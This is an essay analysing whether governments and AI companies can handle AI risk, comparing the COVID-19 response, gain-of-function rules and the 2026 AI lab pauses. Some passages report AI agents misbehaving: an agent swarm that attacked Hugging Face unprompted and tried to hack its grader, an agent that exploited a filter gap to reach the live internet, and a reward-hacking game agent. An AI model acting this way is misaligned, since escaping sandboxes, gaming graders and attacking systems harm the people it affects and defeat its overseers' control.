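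Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, expected the same problem with AI. After an accident, people could say that the company's chief executive was evil and that the accident was not evidence about AI in general. This is a good reason to think that a warning shot can change policy only if it has a clear cause, which COVID-19 did not have.

Other readers doubted that a ban would have been easy. One who disagreed with Yudkowsky said that the NIH had run American biology policy for decades and disliked listening to outsiders, whereas AI had no such agency and officials kept asking experts what to do. Another, Vaniver, shared Yudkowsky's pessimism but explained the lack of a ban much as Mancur Olson explained tariffs. Some virologists' careers depended on the research, while most of the public barely thought about it. Vaniver expected people in the technology industry to fight just as hard if anyone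 seriously tried to restrict their work.

This weakens the claim that gain-of-function research was an easy case, but it gives little support to the optimists. AI companies are also few, well organised and strongly affected by regulation, and they have far more money than virologists.

Some people who thought warning shots would help were relying on AI companies or researchers to respond, rather than governments. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, mainly hoped that warning shots would change the behaviour of companies that already worried about AI risk, and Rohin Shah of DeepMind thought the same. Another commenter, Thomas Larsen, agreed with Soares about governments but thought a warning shot would frighten AI researchers. He guessed there was an 80% chance that it would move many more resources into alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and a 70% chance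 that those resources would then be enough.

The forecaster Eli Lifland estimated the chance that warning shots would turn an otherwise certain catastrophe into a good future. He multiplied four guesses:

- There is a 75% chance of at least one warning shot.
- There is a 50% chance that people concerned about AI have a good plan for using it.
- There is a 35% chance that they have enough influence to carry it out.
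- There is a 5% chance that the plan is enough.

Lifland's result is 0.66%. If a warning shot occurs, it rises to 0.9%, compared with 56% for Larsen. They were answering slightly different questions, and both said their numbers were rough. But the largest part of the gap comes from the last step, which Larsen put at 70% and Lifland at 5%. That step is mostly about how hard it is to make AI safe, so much of their disagreement would remain even if they agreed about governments.

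### Can governments fail at easy things and succeed at hard ones?

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, said the only viable counterargument he had heard was that a government is "big and diverse and crazy", so it can be bad at one task and good at another that is objectively harder. He thought this left perhaps a 10% chance of sensible government action on AI. He also noted that COVID-19 was only one example, and asked for the best cases of governments doing well on problems that resembled AI.

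Readers suggested the bans on chemical weapons and on CFCs, the industrial gases that damaged the ozone layer. Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong writer, remembered the philosopher Anders Sandberg concluding from research on such cases that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them." Chemical weapons are not very effective in modern war, and industry could replace CFCs with something just as good. By that rule AI would be extremely hard to ban.

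A commenter called Mau had a better example. Nuclear weapons have spread very slowly since 1945, although many countries would have gained a great deal from having them. Mau thought limiting their spread had been much harder than banning gain-of-function research would be. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, mostly agreed, but pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb and had the power to pressure them. He also thought AI was far more useful and profitable than the weapons that governments had failed to ban. Mau replied that the example still proved Kokotajlo's point, and that a serious AI accident might give the United States and China a similar shared interest.

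On the Effective Altruism Forum, another critic of Soares listed dangers that governments had dealt with before any disaster:

- **The Y2K bug.** Many computer programs stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies repaired most of the important systems in time. They knew the exact deadline, and any organisation that ignored the problem would have harmed itself.
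- **Asteroids.** In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and it did so in a little over a decade. The search was cheap, astronomers were eager to do it and nobody had a reason to oppose it.
- **Soviet weapons.** In 1991 Congress began paying to secure and dismantle weapons in the collapsing Soviet Union, under a programme named after the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. By the end of 1996 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had given up all the nuclear warheads on their territory.

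The asteroid search is particularly useful evidence that governments can prepare for unfamiliar dangers, because nobody alive had seen a large asteroid hit the Earth and voters were not demanding protection from one. But none of these programmes threatened a large industry, so they give more reason to expect cheap safety measures than to expect governments to stop companies from building something profitable.

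Bensinger replied that the list missed Soares's point. Soares knew that governments had sometimes done well, but he thought AGI was harder than anything they had managed. A plan that relied on governments would make sense only if effective altruists could get at least one government to perform better than any had before. The pandemic was probably their best chance to test whether they could. If they couldn't even get a government to handle pandemics as well as governments had handled Y2K, they should put less of their hope in governments, though small improvements were still worth pursuing.

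This claim is more reasonable than the one in Soares's title. It is about what a small movement can get governments to do, and it could be true even if governments do quite well on their own. But it also relies more on the belief that AGI is harder to handle than anything governments have ever managed, and we can't learn from the pandemic whether that is true. Someone who thinks a few moderate rules would be enough doesn't need governments to do better than they ever have.

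Jacob Cannell, who largely agreed with Soares, added a worrying example of a government listening. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, with help from Albert Einstein, warned the American government that an atomic bomb might be possible. The government took the warning seriously and was competent enough to build one. By the time of this debate, American officials saw AI as part of a contest with China, and one commenter feared that this would make them hurry.

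### How much is one failure worth?

Vaniver admitted that a government's failure at an easy task does not prove that it will fail at a hard one, but thought the failure must count as evidence. Mau agreed, but added that "some evidence" was a much weaker claim than saying policy would probably fail.

Suppose that before the pandemic you thought there was a 25% chance that governments would cope with advanced AI. Then they handle the pandemic badly. You think that governments capable of coping with AI would still have had a 50% chance of failing in this way, and that other governments would have had a 90% chance. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, gives a new estimate of

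0.25 × 0.5 / (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.9) = 0.16.

So the estimate falls from 25% to 16%, which is a real loss of confidence but far from certainty. The vaccine programmes' success is also evidence. If capable governments had a 60% chance of achieving it and the others had 30%, the estimate rises to 27%, slightly higher than before the pandemic.

The second step assumes that once you know which kind of government you are dealing with, its failure to contain the virus has no further bearing on its chances with vaccines. This is doubtful, because that failure caused the panic that made leaders willing to spend billions. The spending may have made a successful vaccine programme likely even for less competent governments. If their chance was 50% instead of 30%, the final estimate is only 18%.

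Pessimists about government who treat late lockdowns, slow tests and empty stockpiles as independent failures will be far too confident in their pessimism, because officials who don't see a danger coming will probably do badly on all three.

| Evidence | Chance that governments cope with AI |
|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 25% |
| One pandemic failure | 16% |
| One failure, then vaccine success | 27% |
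| The same, if panic also helped poor governments to get vaccines | 18% |
| Three failures, treated as independent | 5% |
| One failure that capable governments would make only 10% of the time | 4% |

The last row is closest to Soares's argument. If failure at an easier problem always meant failure at a harder one, no government able to cope with AI could have failed in the pandemic, and the estimate would fall to zero. If such a government had a 10% chance of failing in the pandemic, the estimate would fall to 4%, and if it had a 50% chance, only to 16%. So Soares and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about how often a government that can handle a hard problem fails at an easier one. Nobody in the debate had a systematic count of cases that could settle this.

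### What happened to gain-of-function research?

One reader asked whether Soares would become more hopeful about warning shots if governments restricted gain-of-function research within a year. They didn't, but the United States has since gone much further than he expected:

- **2014:** The Obama administration pauses federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.
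- **2017:** The government ends the pause and starts reviewing risky proposals one at a time.
- **2021:** A Senate bill would make the funding ban permanent, but it stalls.
- **May 2024:** The Biden administration publishes broader rules for reviewing dangerous experiments, to take effect on 6 May 2025.
- **5 May 2025:** President Trump signs an order to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and replace the 2024 rules within 120 days.
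- **July 2026:** The new policy appears.

So Soares was right in October 2022 that the pandemic had not produced a ban, though it did eventually have some effect. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the 2024 rules to the pandemic and to concern about American-funded experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan.

The 2025 changeover was messy. The order came a day before the 2024 rules were due to start, so the Congressional Research Service (2025) could not tell which rules applied. The White House then missed its own deadline, and one person who spoke to Reason (2025) saw no practical reason for the delay. Meanwhile, the government had paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis is a terrible disease, but it is an unlikely source of the next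 pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it.

The new rules, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out almost eleven months late. They forbid federal agencies to fund any experiment that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing one of seven results, which include making a pathogen more harmful, helping it spread or resist treatment, and bringing back an extinct one. If such a result is possible but the risk is not substantial, an independent board must review the experiment first. Researchers and universities that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

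The policy has large gaps. It doesn't cover privately funded research, because that would require a new law, although universities that receive federal money must report such work. Designing a dangerous pathogen on a computer remains legal and generally eligible for federal money, as long as nobody makes the pathogen. Other countries can also continue the research, so the policy is far from the global ban that Soares had in mind.

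Scientists had mixed opinions. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had helped propose challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines, had wanted stricter controls for years and cautiously welcomed the 2025 order. He told reporters that the new policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious diseases. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the banned categories were broad enough to weaken the country's response to future outbreaks (ASM, 2026). A society official said the government should instead invest in safer facilities and better training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

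These worries are understandable, because the wording covers a lot of ordinary work. For example, exposing bacteria to an antibiotic to study how resistance develops may produce bacteria that resist a useful drug, which is one of the seven results. Officials would ban the experiment, review it or leave it alone depending on how they judge the risk to society. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspended projects on hold until the agency had detailed guidance, which was due by mid-November.

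The 2025 order also called for new rules on synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a virus, but this measure has attracted much less attention. In November 2026 the NIH told the researchers it funds that, from July 2027, they must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the new national screening policy, according to Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*.

Anyone who became more pessimistic in 2022 because there was no ban should now reverse part of that change. But the ban's history gives limited comfort. The ban came more than six years after the pandemic began, longer than the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. It also came from an administration that blamed a Chinese laboratory for the virus, not from patient advice by experts, many of whom disliked the result. Wei Dai had feared that partisan politics would prevent effective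 action, but here it helped to produce action, though it also made that action somewhat worse.

Soares's complaint about preparedness has held up better. The Biden administration proposed $30 billion to prepare for future pandemics, but the money was dropped from its main spending bill before that bill became the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Congress still approved some smaller sums. According to one account on the Effective Altruism Forum, the plan's supporters had enough contacts in the administration to get it onto the agenda but not enough power to protect it from competing demands, and hardly any voters were asking for it. The government later cut state pandemic funds and mRNA projects, giving up some of its protection against the next pandemic while it was also stopping risky experiments.

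## How far does a pandemic resemble the problem of governing AI?

Nate Soares treats AI as a harder version of the problem governments faced with COVID-19. Rohin Shah had questioned that comparison in 2020, in a reply to Victoria Krakovna's post about slow takeoff. He accepted that governments had handled the virus worse than they could have, but gave three reasons to expect better with AI. The problems would be more familiar by the time they mattered, there would be years to decide instead of weeks, and people could prevent the harm at its source.

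### Shah's three objections

The claim about familiar problems surprised Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, because nobody has experience of powerful AI. Shah explained that he was judging familiarity as of about two years before it became too late to act. By then, he thought, weaker AI systems would have gone wrong for the same underlying reasons as the dangerous ones, with much milder results. The pandemic, by contrast, brought problems that earlier outbreaks had not. For example, a country short of masks can usually buy them from a place without an epidemic, but in 2020 there was no such place.

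How much people learn from a small failure depends on how broadly they interpret it. Shah mentioned an AI system that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game but went round in circles collecting bonuses. Programmers could treat this as a fault in one game and learn almost nothing about later systems. Or they could treat it as a case of AI doing what its training rewards instead of what its designers want, and solving that problem would solve much of alignment.

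Arnold replied that in 2020 institutions had mostly failed at things they already understood. The FDA obstructed testing. Hospitals did not start re-using protective equipment, although they would clearly have to within a month. Leaders waited three weeks to lock down after simple arithmetic showed that they should. Krakovna added that anyone who expected a respiratory pandemic could have predicted the equipment shortage. Shah conceded Arnold's point and edited his comment to say so, but thought his other two objections still held.

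An incident in 2026 gives some support to both sides. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that nobody had asked the agents to attack their targets, and that they also tried to hack the program that was grading their work. This looks like the same failure as the boat race in a far more capable system, as Shah would have predicted. But a leading company still had not fixed the underlying problem almost ten years after researchers learned about the boat, which is closer to Arnold's complaint.

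Shah's second objection was that institutions might have more time to respond to AI. Most had reacted to the virus within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March 2020, which was too slow for an epidemic that doubled every few days but would be fast enough for AI if the important decisions took several years. He admitted that AI might never produce a crisis that made officials decide quickly. Krakovna had a good answer to the objection. She thought the response in 2020 was most relevant to a takeoff lasting months, and that a slow takeoff was more like the years before the pandemic, when governments had plenty of time to prepare and mostly didn't.

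More than six years have passed since Shah's comment, and governments may not have many more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because AI is helping to build AI. At that rate, Anthropic would make four years' progress at the old speed while a law took two years to pass. Lifland and colleagues expect that some time in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows down, a company will have AI researchers so good that it would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, whose definition of a slow takeoff Krakovna had used, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Many people remain sceptical of such forecasts, but if they are even roughly right, governments that waited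 for clear signs of danger have about as long to act as they had in a pandemic.

The third objection was that people can decide not to build a dangerous AI system but can't decide whether a new virus appears. Krakovna answered that governments can also prevent pandemics, by reducing contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. Shah agreed that these measures lower the risk but said they can't remove it. His argument seems stronger to me, because a virus can jump to humans at any of a great many farms and markets, while a powerful AI system exists only if some organisation spends a lot of money building it. Shah put the chance of human extinction in a slow takeoff below 80%, and probably below 50%, because he expected people to agree not to build AI if making it safe turned out to be impossible.

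### Seven differences

Other writers have compared the two problems in more detail. The table is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time.

| | COVID-19 | Frontier AI | AI is easier or harder to govern | Who argued this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Anyone could spread it | A few companies and chip makers | Easier | Yudkowsky, with reservations |
| Speed | Weeks | Years, or perhaps months | Easier, if there are years | Shah |
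| Visibility of harm | Daily counts of deaths | Small incidents so far | Harder | Krakovna |
| Who profits from the danger | Almost nobody | Some of the world's richest companies | Much harder | Soares and Yudkowsky |
| Where the experts work | Universities and public agencies | Mostly the companies | Harder | Arnold, by implication |
| Threat to the state | Small | Possibly large | Easier | The LessWrong commenter who cited Taiwan |
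| Response to countermeasures | The virus evolves but cannot plan | AI can look for ways round them | Harder | Another participant in that discussion |

A simple count would be misleading, because some of these differences matter much more than others and several of them interact.

Governments' biggest advantage with AI is the small number of actors. To slow the virus, they had to change the behaviour of almost everyone, but they could slow frontier AI by controlling a handful of firms. Those firms also depend on very few suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted that this might help, just as efforts to control nuclear weapons had been helped by many countries' lack of uranium and the difficulty of building centrifuges. But he pointed out that better software keeps reducing the number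 of chips needed for a given level of AI.

His larger worry was profit. Nuclear bombs, he wrote, "did not produce streams of gold", whereas each more powerful AI system will earn more money until one causes a catastrophe, and nobody knows in advance which one. Soares had pointed out that there was little money in gain-of-function research. Anthropic, by contrast, raised $81 billion on 19 November 2026 in the largest stock market debut on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Before the sale, the company had been telling people that its potential market was worth $30 trillion, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

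So having few actors is an advantage only if governments can stand up to them, and Mancur Olson's theory of lobbying predicts trouble here.

People can notice either advanced AI or a pandemic without understanding the danger. One of Krakovna's readers argued that everyone would notice advanced AI, as everyone notices cars, because it would do so much of the world's work. Krakovna agreed about the economic effects but doubted that they would alert people to danger. If every home had a robot, she expected some owners to say that theirs had never tried to take over the world. Amodei makes a similar point about the attack on Hugging Face, which people can easily dismiss because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. As for the pandemic, the commenter who cited Taiwan had helped make an educational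 game about exponential growth, and heard from some policymakers that it finally made the epidemic clear to them, a year after it began.

The same commenter thought governments might take AI more seriously than COVID-19 because AI could threaten governments themselves. The virus killed citizens and ruined businesses, but some states came out of the pandemic with more power. The argument is plausible, though fear for the state could also make a government hurry to build AI before its rivals do. Arnold thought there was a decent chance that the military or some other agency would try to take over a leading project.

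### OpenAI's pause

Soares did not think companies had reached the standard of competence that AGI requires. But his colleague Rob Bensinger thought the best companies were much closer to it than the best governments, and so deserved more of people's hope and attention. Arnold was less sure about companies. He expected their technology specialists to make most of the decisions if things went reasonably well, but thought internal politics would cause failures there too. He predicted that some companies would be as careful as New Zealand had been with the virus, while others would know what to do but be unable to bring themselves to do it.

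A first test came in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, in The Next Web, reports that in August OpenAI had slowed some of its work and accepted new monitoring that takes substantial computing power, while Anthropic said its own safeguards were good enough to continue. On 12 September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. The head of Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, had spoken against the idea two days earlier.

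IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet on 20 September. The agent was practising web searches on a stored copy of the web and was not supposed to reach the real one. It found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a program can look up, and used it to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The company stopped that training run and, soon afterwards, all training and testing of its most capable models.

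A virus can evolve to evade a vaccine, but it can't examine a particular security system and find a flaw in it, so this incident supports the view that AI will be harder to contain. OpenAI had already improved its security in response to the attack on Hugging Face, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that those improvements were insufficient. Engineers can, however, switch off an AI system and change it, which nobody could do to the virus. OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

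The pause is fair evidence for Soares's opinion of companies. Within a week of discovering a problem, OpenAI gave up about eleven days of its most valuable work, though no law required it to. The FDA had taken 16 days to let laboratories work around the CDC's faulty test. But OpenAI had created the danger itself, and it had an easier job because it controlled both the system and the information about it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, admits that safety cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

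### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its stock market debut, Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. No accident had preceded the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it against theft. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

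The delay is long compared with those gaps, but it may barely affect when dangerous AI arrives, because research continues in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimates that it gains two or three days, though he thinks his model's figure is slightly too low. He is more hopeful about a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new frontier model to help develop the next. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period, and Amodei has proposed a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) made their own estimates in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, where "ASI" means artificial superintelligence.

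| Measure | Lifland's estimate of time gained | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | 2–3 days | – |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2–4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | 2–5 months | 126 days |

Lifland's ranges for the waiting periods cover two milestones, the automation of AI research and the later automation of nearly all office work. Gould and Bostock used the model that Lifland's group built, so the two sets of estimates are not independent. A wait has a limited effect in that model because researchers can keep using the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse.

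Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By Lifland's estimate, the six-week delay provides less than 1% of one year, and even Gould and Bostock's 126 days are about a third of a year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) had already compared the September proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading the details in December, he raised the slower speed to 85 km/h.

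Some LessWrong readers wondered whether Anthropic had given up anything. One suggested the company might have just finished pretraining a model and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. A third, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that the company was also moving researchers from capabilities work to safety work, which could matter more than the lost days.

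Dearnaley also explained why a worried company might keep going. A company might believe that the chance of a good outcome is 80% if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. If it stops alone, the rival will probably get there first, so stopping makes a good outcome less likely. The reasoning is valid, but every company can believe that it is the careful one. Like Scott Alexander's fish farmers, two companies that each trusted themselves more than the other would both continue, even if each thought that slowing down together would raise the chance to 90%.

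For that reason the companies can't really replace governments. OpenAI has promised to work on industry standards "with or without government support", but Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without that support. Karpf grants that a race for profit makes AI more dangerous, and asks why the company that is winning the race should decide how fast everyone goes. Even Lifland, who in 2022 gave warning shots less than a 1% chance of saving the future, wants governments to be able to block the training or release of dangerous models. He expects many huge problems with this but thinks it is better than trusting companies to judge their own risks. Soares may be right that the best companies are more competent than governments, but they still have a reason to race.

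### What carries over from the pandemic

The evidence about late reactions applies best to AI, because the causes of delay have little to do with viruses. Acting early against any danger is costly and can look foolish. Experience helps less than one would hope. In a later review of *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Krakovna noted that Britain and Canada banned travel because of the Omicron variant when it was already spreading at home. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

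Knowing which early actions will help is harder with AI than with a pandemic. In 2019 a government could have bought masks knowing they would be useful. Amodei thinks slowing AI development in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. This is a fair point about research, but it was no reason to delay hiring experts or drafting laws.

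AI will probably divide people politically, as COVID-19 did. A participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that AI raises every divisive question that COVID-19 did and several more, such as who should control powerful systems, what values they should have, and whether they could deserve rights. Unlike most epidemiologists during the pandemic, the heads of AI companies who warn that AI is dangerous also stand to make fortunes from it, which makes their motives easy to attack. Amodei complains that when Anthropic asks for regulation, people accuse it of hype or of trying to capture the regulators.

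Evidence about public compliance during the pandemic is much less relevant to governing AI. Lockdowns and vaccination depended on the cooperation of millions of people, and probably on how far they trusted each other. A government that wants to slow frontier AI needs the power to make a few companies comply and inspectors who understand the technology. People's trust in each other would matter only if dangerous models became cheap enough for ordinary people to run.

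The record of drug licensing is the least applicable to AI, although much of the distrust began there. Arnold expected that some future AI regulator would share the FDA's impulse to "wield the one hammer we know how to wield" to justify its existence. Shah doubted that this was fair to the FDA, and Arnold admitted that it wasn't entirely fair. The prediction also didn't match Shah's impression of the people who worked on AI policy. A more basic difference is that the FDA can use a trial to find out whether a drug works, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a frontier model is safe.

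The critics mainly complained that the FDA blocks too much, whereas people who fear AI mostly expect governments to regulate it too little. Delaying AI would have victims too. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei hopes that AI will cure most other diseases. If advanced AI could prevent half of the world's roughly 60 million deaths each year, a year's delay would lead to 30 million deaths. But with about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.4 percentage points. Somebody who thinks the risk of such a catastrophe is smaller than that should worry about an AI regulator that behaves like the FDA. Most of the rationalists who criticised the FDA think the risk is much larger, so by their own reasoning the caution they found excessive for drugs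 might be about right for AI.

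## Could effective altruists change policy on subjects other than AI?

Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger put little hope in governments, partly because they thought effective altruists' attempts to improve pandemic policy had failed. But the movement's largest funder was also paying for campaigns on housing, interest rates, prisons and immigration. Most of this work began years before COVID-19, so it provides a longer record for judging whether outsiders can change what governments do.

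Open Philanthropy did not expect most of its riskier projects to succeed. In a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", it said it was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if success would do enough good. It reasoned that a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths is no better than one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

Open Philanthropy wanted at least $100 of benefit for every dollar it spent on work that mainly helped Americans. The average American had about 100 times the income of the very poor people who receive cash from the charity GiveDirectly. If doubling anyone's income does them the same amount of good, an extra dollar is worth about 100 times as much to the poorer person. A policy grant that produced less than $100 of benefit to Americans per dollar would therefore do less good than giving the money to GiveDirectly's recipients.

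| Subject | Main period and spending | What changed | The funder's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | From 2015, over $20 million | Large reforms in California and New York | A major success |
| Monetary policy | From 2014, over $26 million, including Europe | The US central bank gave more weight to jobs in 2020, then partly reversed this | Worthwhile, with no claim to have changed the bank's policy |
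| Criminal justice | Six years to 2021, over $130 million, then about $50 million to a successor | Some local and state reforms | Some success, but other causes did more good per dollar |
| Immigration | From the mid-2010s, about $15 million | Little | No clear way to win political support |

### Housing

American cities often forbid apartment buildings on most of their land, which raises rents and keeps people away from well-paid jobs. Open Philanthropy's *Land Use Reform* lists 44 grants to change such rules, mostly in a few expensive regions. Its *Urban Institute — Land Use Convening* records an early grant of $97,865 in September 2015. Open Philanthropy then supported the first three national conferences of the "Yes In My Backyard" (YIMBY) movement, which wants cities to allow more homes. It also gave $500,000 to California YIMBY, a new lobbying group whose founders had helped strengthen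 a state housing law in 2017.

Mancur Olson's theory of lobbying suggests these campaigns should have failed. Homeowners who dislike a new building live next to it and vote in local elections, while many of the people who would move in live elsewhere and don't know they would benefit. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* says this kind of opposition had repeatedly defeated earlier reforms.

California YIMBY also lost at first. A bill it sponsored to allow apartments near public transport died in committee in 2018, and a second attempt fell three votes short in the state senate in January 2020. A third, SB 79, became law in October 2025. It overrides local limits to allow buildings of roughly five to nine storeys near major stations and bus routes in the state's most urban counties. California YIMBY's *The Homework* (2025) describes this kind of reform as one of the group's founding goals.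 *YIMBYs rejoice!* (2025), from the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, also celebrates changes to California's environmental review law, which opponents had often used to delay new housing. New York's city council approved "City of Yes", the city's largest zoning reform in 60 years, in December 2024.

But a law can pass without producing many homes. In early 2025 the journalist Ben Christopher reported in CalMatters that several recent California housing laws had "limited to no impact" on supply. They included laws to allow apartments on the sites of failing shopping centres and to let owners divide single-family lots. The finding came from YIMBY Law, a pro-housing group that wanted the laws to work and was receiving money from Open Philanthropy. Some of the laws set expensive conditions, such as requiring developers on shopping-centre sites to pay higher wages and include some cheaper homes.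 Cities also found loopholes in the law on single-family lots.

State housing laws can make a large difference. California issued about 1,300 permits for backyard cottages in 2016 and more than 20,000 in 2022, after the legislature passed laws that stopped cities from blocking them. But the first of those laws passed before California YIMBY existed. SB 79 took effect only in July 2026, so it is too early to judge its effects.

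It is also hard to say how much credit Open Philanthropy deserves. Housing Action Coalition's *2025 Was A Capstone Year for Housing. What's Next?* (2025) explains that the governor got the environmental reform through by threatening to reject the state budget. The Argument's *Have you heard the good news on housing?* attributes the movement's progress in Washington partly to politicians in both parties wanting to address housing costs, and partly to Elizabeth Warren, a sympathetic senator, becoming the senior Democrat on the relevant committee. Activists had spent years developing proposals that these politicians could use. Open Philanthropy was the activists' first major funder, but they might have found another.

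To return $100 per dollar, a $20 million programme must produce $2 billion of benefits. If each extra home is worth roughly $100,000 more to society than it costs to build, the grants must add about 20,000 homes. If the grants deserve a tenth of the credit for the new laws, those laws must lead to 200,000 homes, about two years of construction in California. That seems possible over a decade or two, but the laws that YIMBY Law examined would have produced far fewer.

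### Interest rates, prisons and visas

Open Philanthropy's *Macroeconomic Stabilization Policy* describes a programme that worked on US policy from 2014 to 2021. Open Philanthropy thought that politicians worried too much about inflation and too little about unemployment. It supported Fed Up, a campaign urging the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) to keep interest rates low until more people had jobs. Its grants to Fed Up included $600,000 in 2019 and $465,000 in 2020.

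In August 2020 the Federal Reserve moved in this direction. It would no longer raise interest rates just because unemployment was low, and would let inflation run slightly above 2% after a period below it. But years of low inflation had already persuaded many economists inside the bank, so the change might have happened without any campaign. Inflation reached 9% in 2022, and in 2025 the bank dropped much of the new approach. Economists disagree about how much the approach contributed to inflation. Before the pandemic, when the labour market had improved, Open Philanthropy had already become less sure that low interest rates were right in the short term. It later stopped funding the main American groups, giving one of them, the research group Employ America, a final $1.25 million.

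Criminal justice was by far the largest of the four programmes. In *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, Robinson and Berger (2021) credit the team that ran it with influencing the field's priorities, attracting other large donors and contributing to "some notable wins". The number of people in American prisons fell by about 9% between 2013 and 2019, and by another 15% in 2020. Much of the 2020 fall happened because the pandemic slowed the courts, so the total decline is weak evidence of what the grants achieved.

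Open Philanthropy moved the programme into a separate organisation in 2021 because it thought it could do more good elsewhere. *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*, which Open Philanthropy published in 2019, had raised the standard from $100 of benefit per dollar to about $1,000, to match the best charities working in poor countries. Open Philanthropy reviewed 33 of its grants in American policy and scientific research, and found that staff had expected all of them to return at least $100 per dollar but only eight to return $1,000. Those estimates were probably too high, because the staff who wanted to make a grant usually did the calculation themselves.

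Sempere (2022) was harsher in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*. Sempere estimated that broad reform of the prison system would cost about $8,160 per healthy year of life gained, 33 times the $245 for malaria nets. In 2020 the head of the programme had said that Open Philanthropy put the difference at only about four times. Sempere's estimate is very rough, because it depends on a guess that spending $2–20 billion would have a 1–10% chance of greatly reducing the prison population, and it leaves out any effect on crime. But Sempere and Open Philanthropy agreed that malaria nets were the better use of money, though this does not mean that campaigners cannot change the law.

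The immigration programme fits the pessimists' view better. Open Philanthropy thought letting more people move to rich countries would do enormous good, but later admitted it had never had a clear theory of how to make much higher immigration politically acceptable. It had also tried smaller projects, such as helping Haitians get visas for seasonal farm work in the United States. In January 2018 the Trump administration removed Haiti from the list of countries eligible for these visas. Open Philanthropy's *Immigration Policy (Closed)* shows that the programme has since ended.

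### The $30 billion

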